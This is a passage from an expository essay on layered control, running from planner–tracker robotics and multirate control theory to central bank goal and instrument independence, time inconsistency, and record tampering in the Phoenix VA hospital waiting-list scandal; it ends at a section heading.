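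A penalty also leaves a gap between the plan r and the actual value x. Suppose the planner's cost is ½(r − 1)², which is lowest at r = 1, and the tracker's cost is ½x², which is lowest at x = 0. If r and x must be equal, the total cost is lowest when both are 0.5. With an added penalty of ½ρ(r − x)², the gap is 1/(1 + 2ρ), which is 0.2 for ρ = 2 and about 0.05 for ρ = 10. A price λ on the difference can remove the gap. If λ(r − x) replaces the penalty in the total cost, the planner's best choice is r = 1 − λ and the tracker's is x = λ, so both equal 0.5 when λ = 0.5.

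*Augmented Lagrangian Methods as Layered Control Architectures* (2023) uses this idea to derive layers without first relaxing the problem. It applies ADMM, a standard algorithm that improves r and x in turn, then adjusts a multiplier according to the remaining difference between them. The algorithm's steps form a planner and a tracker. Matni and colleagues call their decomposition one of many possible choices. They have no quantitative method for deciding how many layers a system should have or what the layers should exchange.

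### References down, tracking errors up

The tracker needs only the next stretch of the planned path and the command that goes with it, not the reason the robot is crossing the square. The planner can work without the details of steering as long as it has the robot's position and a limit on how far the robot may stray from the plan. In the example, Matni and colleagues assume a tracking error of at most 0.05 in each coordinate, so the planner keeps its path at least 0.05 inside the walls.

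They also give a theorem that relates this safety margin to the speeds of the two layers. Let h be the distance to an obstacle. The planner chooses velocities at which h shrinks no faster than at the rate αh, so the robot slows down as it approaches. The tracker makes the difference between the actual and the chosen velocity decay at a rate λ. If λ is greater than α, the robot never hits the obstacle, provided that it starts with

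h ≥ K M ‖e‖ / (λ − α)

where e is the initial velocity error, K limits how quickly h changes with position, and M allows for an initial rise in the error. The margin covers the distance that the robot can lose before the velocity error has died away. Take K = M = 1, α = 1 per second and a velocity error of 0.5 metres per second. The required margin is 12.5 centimetres at λ = 5, half a metre at λ = 2 and five metres at λ = 1.1. The theorem thus needs a speed ratio only just above 1, but the robot needs a lot of empty space to use such a low ratio. It also assumes that the velocity error really does decay at the stated rate, which a gust of wind or a slipping wheel can prevent.

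Matni and colleagues report an experiment in which a four-legged robot had to place its feet on stepping stones. With safety constraints in both the planner and the real-time controller, it missed no stones in 140 steps. It failed five times with the constraints only in the real-time controller and six times with them only in the planner. The counts are small and come from one robot, but they suggest that neither layer's check could fully replace the other's.

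### Combining speed and accuracy

From examples like this, Matni and colleagues argue that layers with different strengths can together outperform any one of them, and they call such a combination a "diversity-enabled sweet spot". They compare it to a long journey, where flying is fast but only reaches airports, and walking is slow but reaches any door. Someone who walks to a bus, rides it to an airport, flies, and does the reverse at the other end travels almost as fast as the plane and arrives exactly where they want to be.

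They prove a version of this for a simple fitting problem. If two tasks share one dial, and the first needs it at 0 and the second at 2, the best compromise is 1, which gives each task a squared error of 1. Separate dials would bring both errors to zero. In general, each task's squared error under the best compromise is a quarter of the squared difference between the settings the two tasks need, summed over all the shared dials, so diversity helps only when those settings differ.

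Neither illustration is very relevant to stacked loops. The traveller uses the plane and the bus one after the other, and neither sets a target for the other. The fitting problem doesn't involve time. Their case study of human movement is more relevant. It draws on an experiment in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed–accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control* (Nakahira, Liu and colleagues, 2021). People used a steering wheel to follow a winding trail on a screen while simulated bumps jolted the wheel, much as on a mountain bike. The researchers then added delays to the wheel's signal or made it coarser.

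The errors caused by bumps and by bends in the trail added up. Nakahira and colleagues explain this with a model of two loops: a fast, inaccurate reflex that counters bumps, and a slower, accurate one that uses vision to plan for bends. A nerve of a given thickness can contain a few thick, fast fibres or many thin, slow ones, which together carry more information. In the model, performance is best when the two loops have different mixtures of fibres. The experiment supports the separation into two loops, but the advantage of mixed fibres rests more on the model, since the experiment altered a steering wheel and not the nerves.

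### Plans that the tracker cannot follow

Layering fails when the planner's simple model allows something the real system cannot do. The planner in the robot example treats the robot as a point that can change direction instantly. If the planned path has a right-angled corner and the robot begins to turn only when it gets there, it swings wide by its speed divided by its turning rate. At full speed and the maximum turning rate, that is one unit, or half the width of the square. To stay within the assumed error of 0.05, the robot would have to take the corner at a twentieth of its top speed.

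Plants have a similar problem with targets that no valve position can reach. In his slides, Skogestad warns against using cost as a controlled variable. If the lowest achievable cost is $100 an hour, a target of $90 is impossible, and the controllers may push the plant past its limits trying to reach it, while a target of $110 makes them waste money. He is less worried about differences between the two layers' models, because a controller that integrates its error will reach any feasible steady target even if its model is wrong, though it may take a while.

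To avoid setting references that the lower layer cannot follow, the planner needs the current state, the largest likely tracking error, and the limits on speed, force or valve opening, including whether the system has already reached one of them. In a reactor, the external reset feedback described in the previous section provides the limit information by sending the product controller the temperature the jacket actually reached. The supervisory layer in the plant hierarchy likewise monitors for regulatory controllers that are about to run out of range.

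*Real-Time Kinodynamic Multi-Agent Motion Planning* (2026) includes the tracking error in the space that the planner reserves around each robot. In simulation, a margin of about half a centimetre for ground robots and 1.0 to 1.4 centimetres for quadrotors would have covered 99% of the errors. The quadrotors' controller also reads the planned acceleration 0.06 seconds ahead so that they can tilt in time. *Driving Context-guided Model Predictive Planning and Control for Autonomous Car Racing* (2026) instead gives the planner and tracker the same vehicle model, which makes the planned path drivable from the start but gives the planner more to compute.

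The planner's safety margin depends on the accuracy of the error figure it receives. If an engineer measured an error of 0.05 on a dry floor and it rises to 0.08 on a wet one, the robot can hit the wall while following a path planned 0.05 from it. Anyone who can change the error figure can change which plans count as safe without modifying the planner. *A Contract Theory for Layered Control Architectures* (Mazo, Compton and colleagues, 2024) formalises such interfaces as contracts between layers, which let engineers design each layer separately.

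### Guarantees for layers at different rates

Stamouli, Tsiamis and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Multirate Control of Constrained Linear Systems*, show how to calculate the tracking error in advance. Their planner updates every T_H seconds using a simple model, and their tracker every T_L seconds using a detailed one. They construct a function V of both states that is never smaller than the squared distance between the planned and the actual output. The tracker makes V shrink whenever it exceeds γ² times the squared size of the planner's command. If the two systems start close together, their outputs therefore never differ by more than

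ε = γ ū_max

where ū_max is the largest command that the planner may give. Gentler commands mean a smaller error, and so does a tracker that corrects more of the error at each step. The formula for γ contains the factor √(1 − λ)/λ, where λ reflects how much V shrinks per step. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.4 reduces this factor from 9.5 to 1.9.

The planner then keeps its path ε away from every obstacle and limits its commands so that the tracker stays within its input limits. Stamouli and colleagues prove that the system then respects its input limits at every step of the tracker, and its output limits, such as staying clear of walls, at every step of the planner. The proof does not cover the output limits between planning steps. It requires linear systems without disturbances, states that the controller can measure directly, and a condition that lets the detailed model reproduce the simple model's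 motion. T_H must be a whole multiple of T_L, but the proof sets no minimum ratio. In their simulation of a robot in a maze, running the tracker more often made it more precise.

*Certified Hierarchical Planning and Tracking* (2026) pursues the same goal for nonlinear systems with disturbances. It uses a learned tracker, and the designers characterise the tracker's error for the planner.

*A Robust Control Architecture for Multirate Systems and their Interconnections* (Berberich, 2026) gives a stability test for systems whose controllers update on separate clocks. The intervals between updates may vary irregularly within known limits, and no controller has to be much faster than another. The test requires finding an energy-like function that depends on the time since each controller's last update. If the function decreases between updates and does not increase at any update, the system settles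 from any starting point. The method applies to linear systems. The computation grows exponentially with the number of clocks, but engineers can split a large network into parts and test each separately.

One of his examples gives reason to question the usual way of dividing up computing time. A fast controller updates at least every 0.05 time units and a slow one at least every 0.5, for a total of at least 22 updates per time unit. This design guarantees that disturbances are amplified by no more than a factor of 0.82. Dividing the same 22 updates differently between the controllers lowers this limit to 0.205. The disturbance acts on the part of the system that the slow controller controls, so a large gap in speed was a poor use of the available updates.

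This does not refute Skogestad's rule of 4 to 10, which is for engineers who want to tune each loop without considering the others. Berberich instead designs both controllers together from a known model. *Co-designing a layered control architecture* (2026), by Verhoek, Stamouli, Pappas and Matni, belongs to the same line of research. Berberich says the general theory is still being developed.

### Slow prices for fast controllers

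A slow layer can also coordinate several fast controllers that share something scarce, such as the gas that a group of oil wells uses to lift oil to the surface. In one of the schemes in *A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control Architectures*, a coordinator sets a price for the resource, and each unit adjusts its own use until a little more would cost it as much as it gains. The coordinator updates the price λ by

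λ ← max(0, λ + K (total use − limit))

where K sets the speed of the adjustment. The price rises while the units use too much and falls, but never below zero, while they use too little. The coordinator doesn't need to know the units' costs, because it sees only what they use.

Suppose two units have costs of ½(u₁ − 6)² and ½(u₂ − 4)², where u₁ and u₂ are the amounts they use. Without a price they use 6 and 4, or 10 in total. If the limit falls to 8, a price of 1 reduces their use to 5 and 3.

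Because the coordinator's closed-loop time constant must be at least five times the units', the system meets the shared limit only on the slow timescale. If the units respond in one minute and the coordinator in five, then five minutes after the limit falls the units still exceed it by about 0.8, and after ten minutes by 0.2. This excess may be acceptable for an electricity budget but not for a pressure limit.

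The remedy is to give one unit a second, fast controller, which takes over whenever total use exceeds the limit. In the example, it would quickly cut the first unit's use from 6 to 4. This costs 2 in total, compared with 1 for the best division, but it brings the system back within its limit while the slower price adjustment works towards a cheaper division. The study's principle is to handle feasibility on the fast timescale and optimality on the slow one.

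The scheme depends on accurate measurements of use. If the first unit's meter reads 1 too low, the coordinator stops raising the price when the measured total is 8 but the actual total is 9. The price settles at 0.5, and the two units each use 0.5 more than they should. A fast override that relied on the same meter would allow the same excess.

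## A central bank and its inflation target

In most organisations, senior people plan further ahead than junior ones. A foreman thinks about this week's orders, and a finance director about a loan that falls due in five years. Herbert Simon and Elliott Jaques each proposed an explanation for this in the mid-twentieth century. Neither addressed who may change an organisation's targets, a question that economists have studied closely in central banks.

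### Why senior staff have longer horizons

In *The architecture of complexity* (1962), the American social scientist Herbert Simon argued that complex systems tend to be *nearly decomposable*, meaning that they consist of units whose parts interact strongly with each other and only weakly with the rest of the system. His example is a building with insulated walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles inside each room. If heat passes fifty times more easily through a partition than through a wall, temperatures may even out between the cubicles in a room with a time constant of five minutes, and between rooms with a time constant of about four hours. Each room can therefore be treated as isolated over a few minutes, while over a day it is affected only by the average temperature of the other rooms.

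In a firm, colleagues in one department may talk many times a day, while departments exchange a budget once a month. A manager who coordinates departments therefore deals with slower changes than a manager inside one of them. Simon supported the general idea with mathematics and examples from physics and chemistry, but for executives he relied on the common belief that planning horizons lengthen with rank. In an introduction to a reprint, the philosopher Paul Cilliers calls the assumption of near-decomposability "a little optimistic", because connections across the hierarchy are nonlinear and have effects that are hard to predict. For example, one trader's losses can threaten a whole bank before the next quarterly review.

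Jaques, a Canadian psychoanalyst who advised the British manufacturer Glacier Metal, tried to measure the time horizon of each job. His *time-span of discretion* is the longest period an employee uses their own judgement before a superior would notice that the judgement was slightly below standard. Laner, Grossman and Baker (1969), in *Measurement of Responsibility*, retell his example of a clerk whose manager wants at least 30 invoices checked a day. If the clerk checks 28 or 29, the shortfall takes about two working weeks to become noticeable. Jaques later replaced this definition with a simpler one, the time allowed for the longest task in the job. He reported time-spans from one day to ten years.

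Time-span correlates with rank and pay. *Felt Fair Pay of Small to Medium-Sized Enterprise Owners* (Carraher and Carraher, 2005) cites an earlier study of 180 people in which time-span had a correlation of 0.86 with the pay they considered fair. A thesis summarised by the GO Society, which promotes Jaques's work, found correlations of 0.93 with rank and 0.96 with actual pay at two workplaces. Since pay, rank and project length rise together in most firms, these figures don't show that people see task length as the reason for their pay.

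Laner and his colleagues at Berkeley tried the method in several factories around San Francisco and found that equally competent analysts could get different results for the same job. Glacier's own wage earners had refused to let the method set their pay, even as a trial. The result is also fragile because it depends only on the longest task. Jaques credited a plant manager with tasks of two, three and five years, all planning and construction projects. The Berkeley team found nothing longer than about a year and a half in the daily running of a plant, so an interviewer who didn't hear about the projects would put the job's level 70% too low. The team thought the method more promising for managers, and modelled an organisation as a set of nested feedback loops whose lags depend on the time-spans at each level.

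Jaques's first definition fits a central bank well. If policymakers set the interest rate slightly too low, the error may take a year or two to show up in inflation.

### The Bank of England's four layers

The Bank of England's monetary policy involves four layers of decisions, each more frequent than the one above.

| Decision | Who makes it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| The Bank's objectives | Parliament, by statute | Rarely |
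| The definition of price stability, currently 2% inflation | The Treasury, in a letter called the remit | At least once a year |
| Bank Rate | The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee | Eight times a year |
| Market operations that keep overnight interest rates close to Bank Rate | The Bank's market staff | Every working day |

*Remit for the Monetary Policy Committee*, by the then Chancellor, Rachel Reeves (2024), quotes the two objectives that the Bank of England Act 1998 gives the Bank. The Bank must maintain price stability and, "subject to that", support the government's economic policy, including its objectives for growth and employment. Price stability therefore comes first when the two objectives conflict. In *Getting the right directions*, a speech he gave as a committee member, Alan Taylor recalls Jan Tinbergen's rule that a policymaker needs at least as many instruments as targets.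 The committee has one main instrument, so it cannot always hit both an inflation target and an employment target.

The Act requires the Treasury to define price stability at least once every 12 months (HM Treasury, 2025). In October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, again chose 2%, measured by the 12-month rise in the Consumer Prices Index (CPI). The Office for National Statistics compiles the index, so the Bank cannot do what staff in some public services have done and alter the figure by which the public judges it.

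Bank Rate is the interest rate the Bank pays on money that commercial banks leave with it overnight. A bank that earns 3.75% there has little reason to lend to another bank for much less. The Bank also lends overnight at slightly above Bank Rate, so banks have little reason to pay much more elsewhere. These facilities are open every working day and keep market rates close to the rate the committee has chosen.

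The Bank of England sets Bank Rate eight times a year, about every 46 days, so overnight rates settle long before the next decision. The Treasury sets the remit once a year, only eight times less often, and even this ratio overstates the separation because a change in Bank Rate takes up to about two years to have its full effect on inflation. If the Treasury changed the target every year, the ratio of the time between changes to the time inflation takes to respond fully would be about one half, below the minimum of 4 in Skogestad's rule for process plants.

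The Treasury can revise the target in its yearly remit, but since 1997 it has done so only once, in December 2003, when it moved from 2.5% on an older price index to 2% on the CPI. The CPI usually gave lower readings, so the smaller number did not make the target stricter. ABC Money's *Bank of England tells MPs independence should stay but machinery can improve* (2026) reports the Bank's view that the yearly schedule is unusual and that other countries review such remits perhaps every five years.

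When inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the governor must write an open letter to the Chancellor. The letter has to explain why inflation has moved, what the Bank is doing about it and how long the return to target should take (ABC Money, *Healey keeps Bank of England's 2% inflation target*, 2026). In one such letter, the Bank of England (2026) reported March inflation of 3.3%. The Chancellor's reply, HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2026), acknowledged the Bank's forecast that inflation would dip and then return to 3.3% in the third quarter because of energy costs from the war in Iran.

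The procedure works like the tracking error that a lower layer in a machine sends to the planner. A persistent miss becomes public and the Treasury has a regular chance to respond, but nobody loses their job or pay when a letter is due. In 1998, the economist Charlie Bean estimated that inflation would be far enough from target to need a letter perhaps 40% to 60% of the time. The first letter came only after ten years. Letters have been frequent more recently, and Metals Mine's *UK BOE Inflation Letter*, a page in a trading calendar, lists eight between September 2023 and September 2026.

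### Choosing the goal and choosing the instrument

In 1994 the economists Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer distinguished two kinds of central bank independence. A bank has *goal independence* if it chooses its own target, such as 2% or 4% inflation. It has *instrument independence* if it decides how to meet its target, for example by setting interest rates without a minister's approval. Debelle and Fischer argued that a central bank should have instrument independence but not goal independence. The Bank of England has instrument independence, but the Treasury sets its goal.

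The Bank is like the reactor's jacket controller, but with somewhat more freedom. Its remit is to return inflation to 2% in the medium term, which isn't defined in months, so the committee decides much of the timetable itself. Elected politicians can also influence the lower layer in more ways than an upper controller can. Ministers appoint most of the committee, and in extreme economic circumstances the Act lets the Treasury give the Bank directions on monetary policy, subject to Parliament's approval.

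The level of inflation a country accepts affects savers and borrowers differently, so Debelle and Fischer leave the choice of target to elected politicians. The central bank sets interest rates to meet that target, because this task is more technical and politicians facing an election may be tempted to cut rates too far. The theory of time inconsistency explains why this temptation harms even a decision-maker who understands it.

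### Time inconsistency

A plan is *time-inconsistent* if its maker will later want to break it even though nothing unexpected has happened. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that this problem affects economic policy, and Robert Barro and David Gordon developed the case of inflation in 1983.

Suppose workers and firms agree wages for the coming year based on the inflation they expect. If inflation turns out higher, the real cost of labour falls, firms hire more people and output rises. A policymaker who wants more output therefore has a reason to promise low inflation and then create slightly more than promised. Workers and firms know this and expect the extra inflation from the start.

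A small model makes this precise. Let π be inflation above its ideal rate, in percentage points, and πe the amount that the public expected. The policymaker tries to minimise the loss

½π² + ½λ(a(π − πe) − k)²

The first term is the loss from inflation. In the second, a is the extra output from each point of surprise inflation, k is how far above normal the policymaker wants output to be, and λ is the weight on output. This example uses λ = 0.5, a = 1 and k = 2.

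If the policymaker keeps a promise of zero and the public believes it, output stays normal and the loss is ½ × 0.5 × 2² = 1. But once the public has settled on πe = 0, the policymaker can do better. The best choice of π for a given πe satisfies

π + λa(a(π − πe) − k) = 0

which for these numbers gives π = (πe + 2)/3. With πe = 0, inflation is two thirds of a point, output rises by the same amount and the loss falls to 0.67.

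The public won't be surprised for ever. In the table, people expect each year the inflation they saw the year before.

| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Extra output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise kept | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Year 1 of free choice | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Year 2 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 1.19 |
| Year 3 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.07 | 1.39 |
| Final position | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.50 |

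In the end, inflation is one point higher than it needs to be, output is no higher than normal, and the policymaker is worse off than if the promise had been kept, judged by the same measure the policymaker has used throughout. Barro and Gordon assume that people reason ahead and so expect one point of inflation immediately, which removes even the first year's gain. In general, the extra inflation is λak.

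The policymaker would gain by giving up the right to choose again. *Remaining anchored*, a 2026 speech by the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, describes delegation to an independent central bank as a "commitment device" of this kind. For the two loops to stay separate, the target has to stay fixed while the public forms its expectations and acts on them. If the policymaker can change it after wage contracts are signed, the target moves faster than the process that depends on it.

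Reputation can also help. Suppose that breaking the promise leads to one year of distrust, in which the loss is 1.5 instead of 1. Cheating then reduces the loss by a third of a unit now and increases it by half a unit next year. A policymaker who gives next year's loss at least two thirds as much weight as this year's will therefore keep the promise, but a minister who expects to lose office in six months may break it.

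Economists have raised two serious objections to using this model as an argument for independence. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the US Federal Reserve, argued in 1998 that central bankers don't try to push output above its normal level. If he is right, k = 0 and there is no extra inflation, even without any commitment. Bennett McCallum argued in 1995 that delegation merely moves the problem, because a government that would break its own promise could also change the remit or the law. His point applies to the Treasury's right to rewrite the remit every year. But changing a published target or an Act of Parliament is slower and more visible than changing an interest rate. Workers can allow for the change when they next negotiate, so delegation reduces the temptation to break the promise but doesn't remove it.

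### Inflation in countries with independent central banks

In the best-known comparison, published in 1993, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers ranked 16 industrial countries by central bank independence and compared their average inflation from 1955 to 1988. Countries with more independent banks, such as Germany and Switzerland, had clearly lower inflation. Alesina and Summers found no matching difference in growth or unemployment. This agrees with the model, in which commitment lowers inflation without reducing output.

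Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti reported in 1992 that inflation in developing countries had no clear relation to the central bank's legal independence, but was related to how often governments replaced the bank's governor. A law that protects the governor may have little effect where ministers dismiss governors anyway.

The main objection is that central bank independence may not be what keeps inflation low. Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923, and a public that strongly dislikes inflation may demand both low inflation and an independent bank. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that a politically powerful financial sector, which loses from inflation, explained both. High inflation may also lead a government to sack the bank's governor, rather than the dismissal leading to high inflation. In 1997 Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found that independence explained little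 of the difference in inflation between countries once they allowed for other characteristics, such as openness to trade and past inflation.

Britain's record has the same weakness. ABC Money cites figures from a committee of MPs showing that CPI inflation has averaged 2.5% since 1997, compared with 7.3% over the previous thirty years. But the earlier period includes the oil shocks of the 1970s, inflation fell in most rich countries during the 1980s and 1990s, and Britain had adopted an inflation target in 1992, five years before the Bank of England became independent.

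In a 2010 study, Refet Gürkaynak, Andrew Levin and Eric Swanson looked for an effect of independence itself. They used bond prices to infer the inflation that investors expected many years ahead. In Britain, these expectations moved with each month's economic news before independence in 1997, even though the target already existed, but stopped doing so afterwards. This is better evidence than the averages because the target and independence began at different times. However, it comes from a single country and measures investors' beliefs, not inflation.

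### The Federal Reserve

The United States gives its central bank more control over the criterion. Congress has told the Federal Reserve to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, without setting a number for any of them. In 2012 the Fed's rate-setting committee chose a target of 2% inflation, measured by the price index for personal consumption expenditures, which a separate government agency compiles. The Fed therefore has instrument independence and, within the statute's wording, a good deal of goal independence.

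The Fed has also changed how it judges whether inflation is on target. After a decade in which inflation mostly fell short of 2%, it announced in August 2020 that it would aim for an average of 2% over time, so a period below the target would justify a period moderately above it. It also said that it would respond to shortfalls in employment rather than to deviations in either direction. Inflation then surged in 2021 and 2022, far above what this rule was meant to allow. In August 2025 the Fed dropped both changes but kept the 2% target.

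A fast loop is tampering if it changes its own judging rule without the authority to do so. The Fed has that authority, and it announced both revisions openly at the end of long reviews. It also didn't raise the target in 2022, when a higher one would have made its record look better. The 2020 change did make a moderate overshoot acceptable, though, and economists still disagree about how much it delayed the rise in interest rates in 2021. The slow schedule also had a drawback, because the rule designed for low inflation stayed in force for the five years between the two revisions, through the highest inflation in forty years.

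Since 2025 the main dispute has been about who sits on the Fed's board. Governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". President Trump, who has repeatedly demanded lower rates, tried to fire Governor Lisa Cook in August 2025 over allegations of mortgage fraud from before she joined the Fed. She denies the allegations and calls them a pretext. No president had removed a Fed official since Congress created the institution in 1913 (Khaleej Times, *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook*, 2026).

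On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that Cook could stay while her case continued, because the president had not given her proper notice and a chance to respond. The justices did not decide whether the president could ultimately remove her (Coen, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Trump Cannot Remove Lisa Cook From Fed*). On the same day, they let presidents dismiss the heads of other agencies at will. The law professor Kathryn Judge thinks that being the only remaining exception leaves the Fed less secure than before (Associated Press, 2026, *What the Supreme Court's ruling in the Cook case means*).

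The White House then tried to provide the missing procedure. In October it set up a committee of three administration officials to recommend whether there was cause to remove Cook. The committee's closed hearing is scheduled for 14 December, according to Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026). One member, Kevin Hassett, is the president's chief economic adviser, and Cook's lawyers say his past comments show he has prejudged the case, according to CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes*. Cook declined in mid-November to attend, according to Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). Administration officials have said they may go ahead without her.

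A president who replaces governors can change monetary policy without touching the 2% target. In the model, appointing policymakers who put twice as much weight on output doubles λ and raises the extra inflation from one point to two. Doubts about independence can lower output even if no vote changes. If the public expects one point of extra inflation and the Fed still delivers none, output falls one point below normal. This helps explain why the Supreme Court stressed the appearance of independence as well as independence itself. So far the pressure has not produced the rate cuts that Trump wants. Kevin Warsh, the new chairman he chose, has called a return to 2% his top priority, and in June about half of the Fed's policymakers favoured a rate rise.

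### An energy shock and a fixed target

A fixed inflation target works best when too much or too little spending drives inflation. Raising interest rates then reduces inflation and cools an overheated economy at the same time. A *supply shock*, such as a sudden rise in oil prices, raises inflation and weakens the economy, so raising rates reduces inflation but weakens the economy further.

The war in Iran caused such a shock in 2026. The Bank of England's *Bank Rate maintained at 3.75%* (2026), a record of the committee's March meeting, puts the oil price at over $100 a barrel, about 60% higher than in February. Bailey recalls that before the war, British inflation had been on course to reach about 2% in April, and further rate cuts were likely. The committee voted unanimously to hold the rate at 3.75%. Its members reasoned that monetary policy cannot lower world energy prices but can stop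 them from leading to higher wages and prices at home.

The earlier loss function shows what the policymaker would lose under strict targeting. Suppose k is zero, so the policymaker wants output no higher than normal, and a shock adds three points to inflation while the public still expects the target. Each point of output the policymaker gives up lowers inflation by one point.

| Response | Inflation above target | Output below normal | Loss |
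|---|---|---|---|
| Hold inflation exactly at target | 0 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Leave output alone | 3 | 0 | 4.50 |
| Minimise the total loss | 1 | 2 | 1.50 |

Holding inflation at the target produces a loss 50% higher than letting it rise by one point. The best response depends on λ, which the remit does not specify. A policymaker who cares more about output would allow more inflation. All three figures also assume that people keep expecting inflation to be at the target. If they start to expect the higher rate to last, the policymaker has to give up more output later to bring inflation down.

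The remit deals with this by keeping the inflation target fixed and leaving the speed of return flexible. Taylor explains that the government revised the remit in 2013 to spell out the trade-off between returning inflation to target quickly and avoiding swings in output. The 2% target did not change. After a large shock, the governor also has to defend a timetable for the return to target in the open letter to the Chancellor.

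In *It's not the Bank of England's job to support the Chancellor*, Paul Ormerod (2026) argues that the committee has abused this flexibility. Inflation was below 2% in only one month of the previous five years, yet every change the committee had made to Bank Rate since August 2023 was a cut, taking it from 5.25% to 3.75%. The Bank's own scenarios did not bring inflation under control until 2028. Ormerod thinks an immediate rise to 5% would be reasonable. Two energy shocks fell in that period and an earlier return to 2% would have reduced output, so his figures don't prove that the committee chose the wrong rate. But they show that the remit can rule out little while the "medium term" has no end date, because a committee that always expects to hit the target in two years' time can miss it for a decade without breaking the rule.

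If the Treasury had raised the target to 3% in 2026, inflation of 3.3% would no longer have required open letters. But workers and firms would have expected the target to follow inflation upwards again after the next shock. The government would then have faced the time-inconsistency problem in setting the remit. It can avoid this by revising the target only at scheduled reviews, and for reasons that will outlast the current shock.

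A central bank may have good reasons to change its inflation target. In 2010 Olivier Blanchard, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, and two colleagues asked whether central banks should aim for 4% inflation. Interest rates would then normally be higher, which would leave more room to cut them in a recession. If this argument is right, a country that waits five years for its next review will have weaker recoveries in the meantime, but workers and lenders will have time to allow for the new target before they sign their next contracts.

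## Hospital waiting lists: staff who could edit the record they were judged by

The Bank of England does not compile the inflation figure used to judge whether it has hit its target, but the staff who booked appointments at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospital system in Phoenix also entered the dates from which the department calculated waiting times. In 2014, after whistleblowers alleged that patients had died while waiting, the department's Inspector General compared the recorded waits with the patients' files.

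### A yearly review and a daily diary

New patients were supposed to wait no more than 14 days for an appointment. The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs the department's hospitals, wrote this national goal into employees' performance contracts and reviewed the results once a year. This was the slow loop, and the schedulers' daily work was the fast loop. The timescale ratio, counted in working days, was about 250, far above the 4 to 10 that Skogestad recommends for process plants.

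For a new patient, the clock started when a scheduler created an appointment or, if no slot was free, added the patient to the official Electronic Wait List. For an established patient, it started on the "desired date", the day the patient or doctor wanted the visit, which the scheduler also entered. The people under review therefore supplied the starting point of every wait.

In this example, a patient asks on 1 March to see a doctor as soon as possible and sees one on 24 June. The dates are invented, but each row shows a practice that Phoenix staff described.

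| What the scheduler does | Start date on record | Recorded wait |
|---|---|---|
| Enters the request on the day it arrives | 1 March | 115 days |
| Keeps a printout of the request in a drawer, then books on 31 May | 31 May | 24 days |
| Books a new patient's slot again on 20 June, overwriting the first booking | 20 June | 4 days |
| Enters the appointment date as an established patient's desired date | 24 June | 0 days |

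These practices were common. The VA Office of Inspector General's final report, *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014), draws on interviews with 79 staff. Of the 40 asked about desired dates, 30 used whatever date was available as the desired date. Of the 55 asked about printouts, 28 had made or received them. Supervisors also told schedulers to go through a list of appointments with waits of over 14 days, and 11 of the 34 staff who knew of this list said they had "fixed" entries or been told to.

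### The recorded wait and the real one

The auditors sorted the 12,341 first primary care appointments that Phoenix completed in fiscal year 2013 into eight groups, by month and by whether the patient had been on the official list or had a pending referral. They then drew a random sample of 226. For each sampled appointment, they looked for the earliest sign that the patient wanted care and counted the wait from then. A second sample, of 80 appointments, covered new and established patients in the summer of 2013. The first two rows below come from the interim report, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014), and the others come from the final report.

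| | Phoenix's figure | Auditors' figure |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait of new patients | 24 days | 115 days |
| New patients who waited over 14 days | 43% | about 84% |
| New patients seen within 14 days, August 2013 | 50% | about 16% |
| All patients seen within 7 days of the desired date, June to August 2013 | 86% | about 59% |

The final report estimates that 13.4% of new patients over the whole year got an appointment within 14 days (90% confidence interval 4.8% to 22.1%). Even the upper end of that range is less than half of the 57% in Phoenix's data. The sample contains only completed appointments, so it leaves out everyone who was still waiting, but at least a quarter of the patients in it had received some care at Phoenix while they waited, for example in the emergency department.

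In April 2014 the official list held about 1,400 patients. By May the auditors had found another 1,700 who were waiting but not on the list, and by August they had found more than 3,500. Many were on a computer-generated list of new enrolees that the schedulers never used. Others had phoned a helpline, whose staff printed their details and left the booking to someone else.

The reports are more cautious about deaths than much of the public debate was. A whistleblower had alleged that 40 veterans died while waiting. The auditors did find 40 patients who had died while on the official list, though a patient waiting for a primary care doctor might already have been seeing a cardiologist. They examined the files of 3,409 patients and found 28 with clinically significant delays, six of whom had died. The final report says it cannot "conclusively assert" that a lack of timely care caused the deaths,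 which leaves open whether delays contributed to some of them.

### Gaming and tampering at Phoenix

Entering a false desired date or overwriting a booking to reset its start date is tampering. Other staff improved their scores while keeping accurate records. The director, Sharon Helman, had set a local goal that every primary care doctor's third-next free appointment should be at most seven days away. A doctor can meet this goal by leaving slots empty. The chief of primary care, Christopher Burke, noticed a doctor whose third-next slot was only a day or two away and whose 8 a.m. slots had mostly gone unused in the previous month.

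Burke also tried to explain why half of new patients seemed to get appointments within 14 days when more than 1,000 were on a list meant for people who could not get one within 90. He guessed that the clerks were filling only the slots in the next month or so and leaving hundreds of later ones empty, so each patient's recorded wait began shortly before the visit. When the clerks began to clear the list faster, the share seen within 14 days fell from 50% to 35%, even though the service was improving. Burke had asked whether anyone had told the clerks to book this way. He was told no, and blamed poor management.

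The printouts are harder to classify. VHA counted a new patient's wait only from when a scheduler made an entry, so a scheduler who was slow to make one exploited the rule without writing anything false. But VHA also banned all waiting lists other than the official one, and every printout in a drawer made that list incomplete. According to the auditors, delays before the first entry caused most of the gap between 24 and 115 days for new patients. A check for altered dates would have missed these delays.

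Helman's 2013 appraisal was based partly on these figures. She received a 1.5% pay rise and an award of $8,495, but the department later withdrew both.

### Why headquarters missed it

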